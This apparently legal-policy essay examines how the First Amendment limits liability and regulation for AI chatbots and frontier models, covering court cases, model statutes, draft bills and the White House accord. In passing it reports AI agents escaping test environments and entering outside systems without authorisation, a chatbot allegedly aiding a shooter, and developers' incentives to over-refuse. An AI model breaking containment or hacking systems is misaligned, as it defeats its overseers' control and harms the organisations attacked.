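Suppose a developer earns a tenth of a cent from each answer about mixing medicines, and its model gives 100 million such answers a year. Those answers bring in $100,000. If one answer in a billion contributes to a death, and each death costs the company $5 million in damages, it will pay an average of $500,000 a year. The company would save money by making the model refuse all questions on the subject, even though nearly every answer is harmless and many are useful.

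Tone argues that developers have more reason than newspapers to censor themselves. An editor can read every sentence before publication, but nobody can check every answer a chatbot might give, so a developer has to use blunt tools that may block entire subjects. Developers would probably block practical advice first, because people act on it.

A developer threatened with lawsuits could make its model's answers more accurate instead of refusing to give them, and one that refused too often would lose customers. The pressure to refuse is greater under strict product liability than under negligence. A company pays for negligence only if it owed the injured person a duty and failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it can owe damages for a defective product however careful it was.

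Tort law is also harder to challenge in advance than a statute. xAI could sue Minnesota before the nudification ban took effect, but a developer generally cannot raise a First Amendment defence to a tort claim until an injured person sues. It may then settle, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*, and change its product without any court deciding whether the First Amendment barred the claim.

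### A mushroom guide and a murder manual

In 1988 two people ate mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

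Other courts have ruled the same way in suits over entertainment. Tone describes a mother's suit against the maker of *Dungeons & Dragons* over the suicide of her son, a devoted player. The Sixth Circuit rejected her claim because it feared that the only practical way to keep the game from a "mentally fragile" person would be to stop selling it.

The mushroom case only partly favours AI companies. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too. An injured user can therefore argue that a chatbot is like that software, even if the developer compares its answers to the book.

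*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the main precedent for allowing such lawsuits. James Perry murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting him. Paladin agreed, only for its motion to end the case, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. Paladin later settled, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

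The judges thought a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent from the book's text and marketing even without the concession. But they cautioned that the First Amendment may bar liability when a publisher merely foresees or knows that someone could misuse its information, as the publisher of a chemistry textbook might.

### Whose intent counts when a model writes the text

Paladin chose to publish a finished manuscript, whereas a chatbot writes each answer on request. No one can sue a model, because it is not a legal person, so a plaintiff would have to prove intent from the developer's own decisions. That would be easy if a company sold a model as a tool for murderers, but much harder if the developer of a general assistant trained it to refuse requests for help with murder and the training sometimes failed.

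Tone compares such a developer to Twitter. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the company had not aided a terrorist attack by failing to do enough about terrorists on its site. But terrorists wrote their own posts on Twitter, whereas a chatbot composes the answer. That makes the developer more than a bystander, but it does not show that anyone there wanted the crime to happen.

Repeated warnings could strengthen a case, because an injured person could argue that the harm was foreseeable if the company knew a user was dangerous and kept serving him. The law firm Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, on behalf of a plaintiff called Jane Doe, begins with negligent entrustment, a claim often brought against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver. The advantage of this claim is that it focuses more on whom the company served than on what the model wrote. Proof that the company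 knew of the danger might establish negligence, but it would not by itself establish the intent in *Rice*.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Defamation claims are necessarily about content, and the First Amendment allows them within limits. An early ruling on chatbot output shows how hard they can be to win. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host who supports gun rights, of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and never published it.

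Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia trial judge, Tracie Cason, ruled against him in May 2025 for three main reasons. She found that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or, as a public figure must prove, that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Finally, she found that he had suffered no harm.

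The judge did not rule out that a chatbot's output can be defamatory. A private person whose employer believed a false answer about her and fired her would have a much better case. So would someone who had reported the error to a developer that then did nothing, because people at the company would have known about the error.

The warnings that helped OpenAI in Georgia may not protect it everywhere. Tone quotes the law professor Jane Bambauer, who says courts treat generally available speech as "buyer beware" unless the speaker gives some sort of warranty. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI advertisements that do not mention errors, and chief executive Sam Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A general disclaimer should count for less the more a company encourages people to rely on its model.

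### Faulty design or harmful content

Plaintiffs can avoid the problem of intent by claiming that the chatbot is a defective product. Regardless of anyone's intent, a design may be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits and the maker could have used a safer alternative.

Florida uses both tests against OpenAI. It argues that ordinary consumers would not expect ChatGPT to give unprompted suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), plaintiffs in other suits say a safer ChatGPT would have refused or ended conversations about self-harm and referred users to crisis help. A jury that accepted this argument would in effect impose a requirement to refuse that no legislature had passed.

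One way to separate design from content is to ask whether a plaintiff can describe the defect without referring to what the model wrote.

| Claimed defect | Can a plaintiff describe it without the model's words? | What the developer would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The free version has no age check | Yes | Who can use the chatbot |
| The company collects young children's data without a parent's consent | Yes | What data it keeps |
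| The company advertises the chatbot as safe for teenagers | Mostly, though proof that the claim is false depends partly on the answers | Its advertising |
| The system misses signs that a user is planning an attack | Partly, because the user's words matter most | How it detects threats and responds to them |
| The chatbot volunteers suggestions about violence | No | Its answers |
| The chatbot continues a conversation about suicide | No | Its answers |

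The test is less clear when the defect doesn't involve words but the injury comes from them. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let claims about missing age checks proceed. Another court was stricter when a family sued Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide. The family blamed Netflix's algorithm for targeting vulnerable children, but Tone recounts that the judge answered, "Without the content, there would be no claim." Lyons would treat *Garcia* like the Netflix case, because the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words.

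*Snyder* gives Lyons's approach some support, but that approach would turn almost every safety feature into a speech question, since a chatbot harms people mainly through words. The remedy a claim calls for is a better guide to how much speech it would restrict. An age check leaves every answer available to adults who pass it, while a duty to refuse a subject denies adults answers on that subject too. Minors also have speech rights, so an age check still needs a justification.

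### The Florida State University shooting

Phoenix Ikner killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Florida's complaint, he had asked ChatGPT how many victims would attract national attention, when the student union was busiest and what would happen if there were a mass shooting there. The state alleges that, minutes before the attack, ChatGPT also explained how to operate his gun.

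Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of those killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her lawyers argue that the conversations as a whole would have alarmed any thinking human, but that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" (complaint quoted in Orlando Weekly). A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

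OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a First Amendment defence, and Joshi replied that the company cannot use free speech to shield its conduct, Law360 reported. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on that defence.

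A company spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. On that account, the individual answers resemble the mushroom guide, since a visitor could also ask when a student union is busy. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that someone afraid of school shootings might well ask what would happen after one.

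Joshi's argument about the pattern of questions is stronger than a complaint about any single answer, and a precedent that binds federal courts in Florida may help her. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a negligence award against a magazine after a gunman's advertisement for work in its pages led to a murder. Under the court's test, a publisher could be liable without intent if the advertisement itself would have alerted a reasonable publisher to an unacceptable danger. The court did not require publishers to investigate.

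OpenAI can distinguish *Braun* because an advertisement offering criminal services has little First Amendment protection. It can also argue that the magazine had only one advertisement to read, while ChatGPT has an enormous number of conversations. But a developer can scan conversations automatically and detect patterns that no human reader would see. Requiring such scans would cause false alarms about frightened students and crime novelists.

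### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include negligence, defective design, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, called the suit a likely "plaintiff's playbook" for others. The safest claims to copy are those about age checks, data collection and OpenAI's own advertising, because they do not require a court to decide what a chatbot may write.

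The only ruling so far in Florida's suit against OpenAI is about which court should hear it. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in September, finding no federal jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT. He also objects to the chatbot's humanlike manner, including its use of the first person. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

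Damages make a company pay for a past injury, but this injunction would control what it may build and offer in future. An order against false safety claims would be fairly easy to defend, because misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection. An order to stop ChatGPT from writing "I" would regulate the wording of its answers. The request to halt new models is the broadest. If a court accepted that users have a right to receive a model's output, it would have to treat that order much like a licence requirement.

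Uthmeier's evidence includes break-ins by OpenAI's agents into outside computer systems. Tone accepts that the First Amendment may matter less when liability targets what an AI system does rather than what it says. The break-ins therefore give Florida a reason to demand better containment, whether or not anyone reads the output, but they do not justify a rule about first-person language.

Florida's lawyers also argue that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such restrictions and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". That could weaken the company's own objections, but it would not remove the objection that the order keeps information from ChatGPT's users, who never asked for the restrictions.

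## Could a law require frontier models to refuse dangerous requests?

By early December 2026, no American court appeared to have ruled on a law requiring general-purpose models to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Legislators have so far preferred to require disclosure. A House draft closely tracked the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Leading developers already choose to train their models to refuse such requests, but a statute would require them to do so.

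A court reviewing a law that requires models to refuse dangerous requests would have to reason from older cases about people who taught or published something dangerous. Most of those decisions depended on what the speaker wanted to happen.

### Why intent matters

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects most talk of crime and created the modern test for incitement. The Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a filmed rally that there might have to be "revengeance" against the government. A model's explanation of how to grow a pathogen would almost never count as incitement to imminent crime, because nobody is urging the reader to act and the work would take weeks or months.

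Instructions differ from advocacy, which is partly why *Brandenburg* did not protect the publisher of the murder manual in *Rice v. Paladin*. The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct fits instructions better. It goes back to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union of ice deliverers picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to non-union drivers. An agreement to refuse those sales would have been a crime under Missouri law. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the picketing because the union was using speech to bring about an illegal agreement.

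*United States v. Hansen* (2023) shows how much this exception depends on intent. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through "adult adoption". Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to stay in the country illegally. Read literally, the law might have covered a grandmother who begged her family not to leave. The Court upheld it 7–2 by reading it to cover only people who solicit a specific illegal act or intentionally help someone commit it.

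Congress wrote a similar limit into the 1999 federal ban on teaching bomb-making, 18 U.S.C. 842(p). The ban covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, and carries up to 20 years in prison. Someone who teaches or publishes this information violates the ban only if they intend people to use it for a federal crime of violence, or know that a particular recipient intends to. A chemistry lecturer without that intent or knowledge doesn't violate it, even if a student later builds a bomb.

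An AI developer is usually safe from prosecution under 842(p) too. Prosecutors might prove knowledge if an employee read a conversation in which a user announced an attack, and the employee then let the model keep helping him. But when a user hides his purpose, nobody at the company has the intent or knowledge that 842(p) requires. A refusal mandate would cover these cases by dropping the intent or knowledge requirement, which has been the strongest basis for defending laws on dangerous instructions.

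### Two attempts to keep knowledge from spreading

In 1979 the federal government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had pieced together the design from unclassified sources and interviews for an article in *The Progressive*. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on nuclear weapons even when a private citizen works it out. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner. He issued a preliminary injunction because a mistaken decision to allow publication could be irreversible.

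The injunction lasted about six months. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, then printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. *Progressive* is therefore a weak precedent, because it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. Mark and Scher propose the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying AI research. But they note that few courts have ruled on such schemes, partly because a trial can expose the secret that prosecutors want to protect.

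*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is better authority because the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. The government argued that the ban regulated conduct, but Chief Justice Roberts disagreed because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said to the groups. They could share general knowledge, but not teach a specific skill or give advice based on specialised knowledge. The Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny, and the ban survived 6–3 because the majority deferred to Congress and the State Department on how terrorist groups exploit any kind of help.

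A legislature could copy that distinction between a specific skill and general knowledge, but it could not safely rely on the rest of the reasoning. The ruling covers only coordinated help, and Roberts said the Court was not approving the same ban for domestic organisations. A refusal mandate would apply to millions of Americans with no connection to terrorism.

### Four model statutes

The outcome depends heavily on drafting. Consider four invented statutes:

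1. *The pathogen statute.* A developer must ensure that its model does not explain how to make a pathogen on the federal list of dangerous biological agents.
2. *The release statute.* No one may release a model that scores above a set threshold on an official test of dangerous capabilities until the Secretary of Commerce has approved its safeguards.
3. *The care statute.* A developer must take reasonable care to prevent its model from causing or materially enabling more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
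4. *The agent statute.* A developer must take reasonable measures to prevent its AI agents from entering a computer without the owner's permission.

| | Content-based? | Prior restraint? | Rule on conduct? | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen statute | Yes, by subject | Probably not, unless officials approve the filter | No | Strict scrutiny, if output is speech |
| Release statute | Depends on what the official test measures | Yes, if the model or its output is protected | Partly, if the test measures what a model does by itself | Intermediate scrutiny at best, plus the rules on licensing |
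| Care statute | Not in its wording, but in some applications | No | Yes for security, no for answers | Varies with the application |
| Agent statute | No | No | Yes | Rational basis review, or intermediate scrutiny |

### The pathogen statute

A law requiring frontier models to refuse dangerous requests would be the simplest kind of refusal mandate. It would be content-based but viewpoint-neutral, so strict scrutiny would probably apply, though Justice Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* leaves some doubt.

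Barthold predicts that most current proposals to regulate AI output would trigger strict scrutiny and fail it. He mainly criticizes bans on AI companions for minors and on AI giving expert advice, where the feared harm is much smaller than an epidemic. Atkinson and colleagues would avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that the output is not speech. They accept that if it is speech, a rule against telling users how to build a bomb may be a prior restraint.

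A statute that only imposes fines is probably not a prior restraint. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished orders that forbid future speech from penalties for past speech. Under such a statute, a developer could let its model answer and then defend the answer in court. A law is more likely to be a prior restraint if officials must approve the filter or tell companies which text to block. In 2004 a federal judge in Pennsylvania struck down a law under which officials could make internet providers block websites with child sexual abuse material. The providers had blocked fewer than 400 such sites, along with more than a million innocent ones that shared their internet addresses. The judge treated the law as both a prior restraint and a burden on too much lawful speech.

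The words "must ensure" also make a developer liable for every failure, however good its safeguards. Like the bookseller in *Smith v. California*, the developer would probably be too cautious, and it might block most questions about microbiology.

No court would doubt that preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest. The two sides would dispute whether the statute is the least restrictive way to serve that interest. Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the argument.

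### A worked example of tailoring

Suppose people ask a model 1,000,000 biology questions, 100 of them malicious. A filter stops 95 of the malicious questions but also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the other 999,900, so 9,999 lawful questions go unanswered.

A challenger would say that the filter blocks about 105 lawful questions for every malicious one. The refused users might include vaccine researchers, nurses and students, while five malicious users still get answers.

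The state would reply that 99 per cent of lawful questions get through, and that most of the 9,999 people refused could find their answers in a textbook. It would also stress the size of the harm. Suppose each malicious answer creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Each answer then causes one death on average, so by blocking 95 of them the filter prevents an average of 95 deaths.

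That figure assumes that the 95 users can't get the instructions elsewhere. If 90 of them could find equally good instructions online, the filter saves only five lives, and users still lose just as many answers. So the challenger would fill the record with published protocols, and would point out that the hydrogen bomb injunction ended once a newspaper printed the information. The state would answer that the judge was worried because Morland had assembled unclassified sources into something more useful. A model can do that for any user, and can then explain why an experiment failed.

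Courts would also ask whether the state could block fewer lawful answers. A second check that restored nine in ten of the wrongly blocked answers would leave about 1,000 blocked. If that check also let through five malicious requests, the state could object that the alternative was less effective. Under strict scrutiny, a less restrictive method counts against a law only if it works about as well. The state could also allow access for verified researchers. In 2003, the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required libraries to install pornography filters as a condition of funding, and several justices relied on the fact that an adult could ask a librarian to turn the filter off.

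Real filters may do better than the hypothetical one. Sharma and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their system blocked over 95 per cent of automated attempts to get round a model's safeguards, while raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. But most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with biology, so a judge would want the error rate among legitimate virology questions, which look far more like the forbidden ones.

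### How much models help an attacker

The state would also need evidence that a model lets an attacker do more than they could without it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reached different conclusions, largely because they measured different tasks.

Access to a model has greatly improved people's performance on written tasks. In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it reported a small trial in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Roughly nine in ten participants said that the models' safeguards had given them little trouble. A state could use this finding to argue that voluntary refusals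 are not enough, and a challenger could use it to argue that mandatory refusals would also let dangerous requests through.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted the laboratory steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic code. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference well within what chance could produce. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks.

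That trial is the best evidence for a challenger because it tested people on hands-on work. Its age is a serious weakness, since the participants used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of December 2026. It also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step.

The result could depend on how much proof a court demands. The Supreme Court found a correlation insufficient in *Brown*, the violent video game case, but accepted an informed prediction in *Holder*. A state would argue that nobody should have to wait for an epidemic to prove causation, and judges would probably be receptive if the state had tested current models.

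A legislature could improve its chances with a narrower text:

> A developer must take reasonable measures to prevent its model from giving specific, practical instructions for making a listed pathogen, if the instructions are not readily available elsewhere. This section does not apply to verified researchers.

This version follows the distinction in *Holder* between specific skills and general knowledge, and it would leave nearly all biology teaching unrestricted. The exception for public information would be the hardest part to apply. Each fact in an answer may be public while the combination is not, and the statute would have to specify whether the exception covers such an answer. I still would not call the redraft safe, because strict scrutiny would apply and no precedent upholds a ban on giving information to the general public that applies regardless of intent.

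### The release statute

A capability threshold is a test result above which a rule applies. Legislators have more often based thresholds on the computing power used to train a model. The House draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, would start at 10^25 operations for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

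A computing threshold looks content-neutral because it ignores a model's output, but it covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. A capability test identifies dangerous models more accurately. But if it measures whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, officials are deciding whether to allow the model's release based on the content of its answers.

A trigger based on whether the model can break into a network by itself avoids that problem, and the government could then ask for intermediate scrutiny, as in *TikTok v. Garland*. But if a court held that the First Amendment protects the model or its output, the release statute would still not meet *Freedman*'s requirements, because it sets no deadline, gives the Secretary no standard for approving safeguards, and leaves it to the developer to sue.

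### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, avoids most of those defects. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there.

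Safety advocates objected to this part of the draft. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thinks the draft would make such orders harder to get than under existing law.

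Those objections may be right about safety policy, but the court petition is the draft's greatest constitutional strength. The Commerce Department would bear the burden that a film censor bears under *Freedman*. The requirement of imminent harm also resembles what courts require before allowing a classic prior restraint.

Some of the draft's limits go further than the First Amendment requires. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court deferred to the executive on a question of national security, so Congress could let judges give some weight to the department's expertise. Congress could also tell the court to consider the deaths that an order might prevent. The word "imminent" may cause the most trouble in practice. If a model could help a group build a weapon over 18 months, a judge might find the danger grave but not imminent, and refuse to act until someone had copied the model's answers.

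The rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives introduced in July, relies on audits, risk frameworks and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them, which restricts much less speech than licensing models.

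Audits can still affect what models generate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned about an earlier House draft that combined required audits with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It feared that developers would restrict lawful output to satisfy their auditors. It wanted Congress to make the duties content-neutral and to keep them from suppressing content beyond a short list of catastrophic harms. These two requests are in tension, because a rule about instructions for bioweapons is content-based however short the list is.

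Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill put the company's June proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws.

### The care statute

A general duty of care mentions neither speech nor any particular subject, so a facial challenge would be difficult. Under *Moody*, a challenger would have to account for everything the statute covers, including conduct such as failing to protect a model's weights from theft or to keep a model from escaping.

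The First Amendment problem would arise when the state applied the statute to a model's answer. Suppose a man learned from a chatbot how to poison a reservoir, and the attorney general claimed that a careful developer would have made the model refuse. The claim would depend on the answer's content, as liability did in *Snyder v. Phelps*. A court would probably require the state to give a strong justification for applying the statute this way, even if it left the rest of the statute in force.

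California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. A similar exclusion would strengthen the care statute by addressing much of the challenger's case in the worked example.

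Vagueness is a smaller problem than it may seem, because juries have applied the standard of reasonable care for well over a century and the care statute names the harm to avoid. But a developer of a new technology has few settled practices to follow. If fines were large and guidance scarce, a cautious company might comply by making its models refuse whole subjects. A legislature could reduce this burden on speech by specifying safeguards that would satisfy the standard.

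### The agent statute

An agent that breaks into a hospital's computer does what the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already forbids people to do. The Act has made intentional unauthorised access a federal crime since 1986, and a hacker cannot defend himself by pointing out that he typed words. The commands that an agent sends to a server are also text, but they instruct a machine, and the Second Circuit left that kind of communication outside the First Amendment in *Corley*.

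The danger is also well documented, so the state would not have to rely on a disputed prediction about what readers might learn. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own.

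The statute lets the developer choose its precautions. The developer could cut off internet access during tests, require a person's approval for risky steps, or monitor what the agent does. A duty to remove all knowledge of hacking from the model would be much harder to defend, because it would also stop the model from teaching a student how attacks work or helping a company find its own weak points.

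The agent statute should define "permission" so that an agent lacks it when it gets past a password or other barrier, but not when it merely ignores a website's terms of use. Many websites forbid automated visits in their terms, and journalists and researchers sometimes break those terms to investigate a company. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles to test whether job sites discriminated. A federal judge in Washington read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in a similar way, holding that breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the Act, and so avoided the academics' First Amendment claim.

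The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the House in July, would allow shutdown orders. These raise a further question because they stop a model's lawful answers as well as its hacking. The sponsors unveiled the bill after an OpenAI model carried out a hack autonomously (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

The best precedent for an order to shut down a model is the 1986 ruling that let officials close a bookshop over prostitution on the premises. An order to stop a model that is attacking a power grid would likewise be unrelated to what the model tells its users. The comparison would fail if officials kept the model offline after the developer had contained the agent, or used a minor break-in as an excuse to silence a chatbot whose answers they disliked.

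### The White House accord

The government can seek promises from companies instead of passing laws. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Mascellino describes its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies are to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

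The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. If a model refused to answer a user's question about viruses, the user would therefore have no First Amendment claim unless officials had used threats to secure the refusal, the kind of coercion the NRA alleged in *Vullo*.

The accord could still affect a case about a mandatory rule. In *Brown*, the video game industry already had a voluntary rating system that kept most violent games from children, and the Supreme Court thought the remaining gap too modest to justify a law. A developer could argue that voluntary refusals also leave too small a gap. But that gap is more dangerous than the one in *Brown*, because a single company outside the accord could release a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

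Mark and Scher's history of nuclear secrecy gives an example of successful voluntary restraint. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made faulty measurements, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the finding worked because few people had it and they all kept it secret. Six companies cannot achieve the same result through restraint if others publish models with similar abilities.

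### The suit to halt development

In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

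An injunction would be government action even though private groups brought the case, just as the award of damages was in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. It would reach further than any of the four model statutes because it would stop models before anyone had tested what they could do. The Supreme Court requires an injunction that restricts speech to burden no more speech than necessary, even if the injunction is content-neutral. A complete halt would have trouble meeting that standard if the court had not first tried narrower orders on containment or security.

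The plaintiffs can argue that training a model is an industrial process and that nobody is speaking while the computers run. That argument is strongest if the feared harm is a system acting outside human control, and weakest if the harm would come from something a user might read. The companies would answer that the First Amendment also applies when a state blocks the means of producing speech, as it would if the state shut down a newspaper's printing press.

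The complaint also cites warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The First Amendment does not prevent this, because the Supreme Court has long allowed parties to use a person's words as evidence. But if those warnings helped win an order against the companies, their lawyers would probably advise them to say less about the risks.
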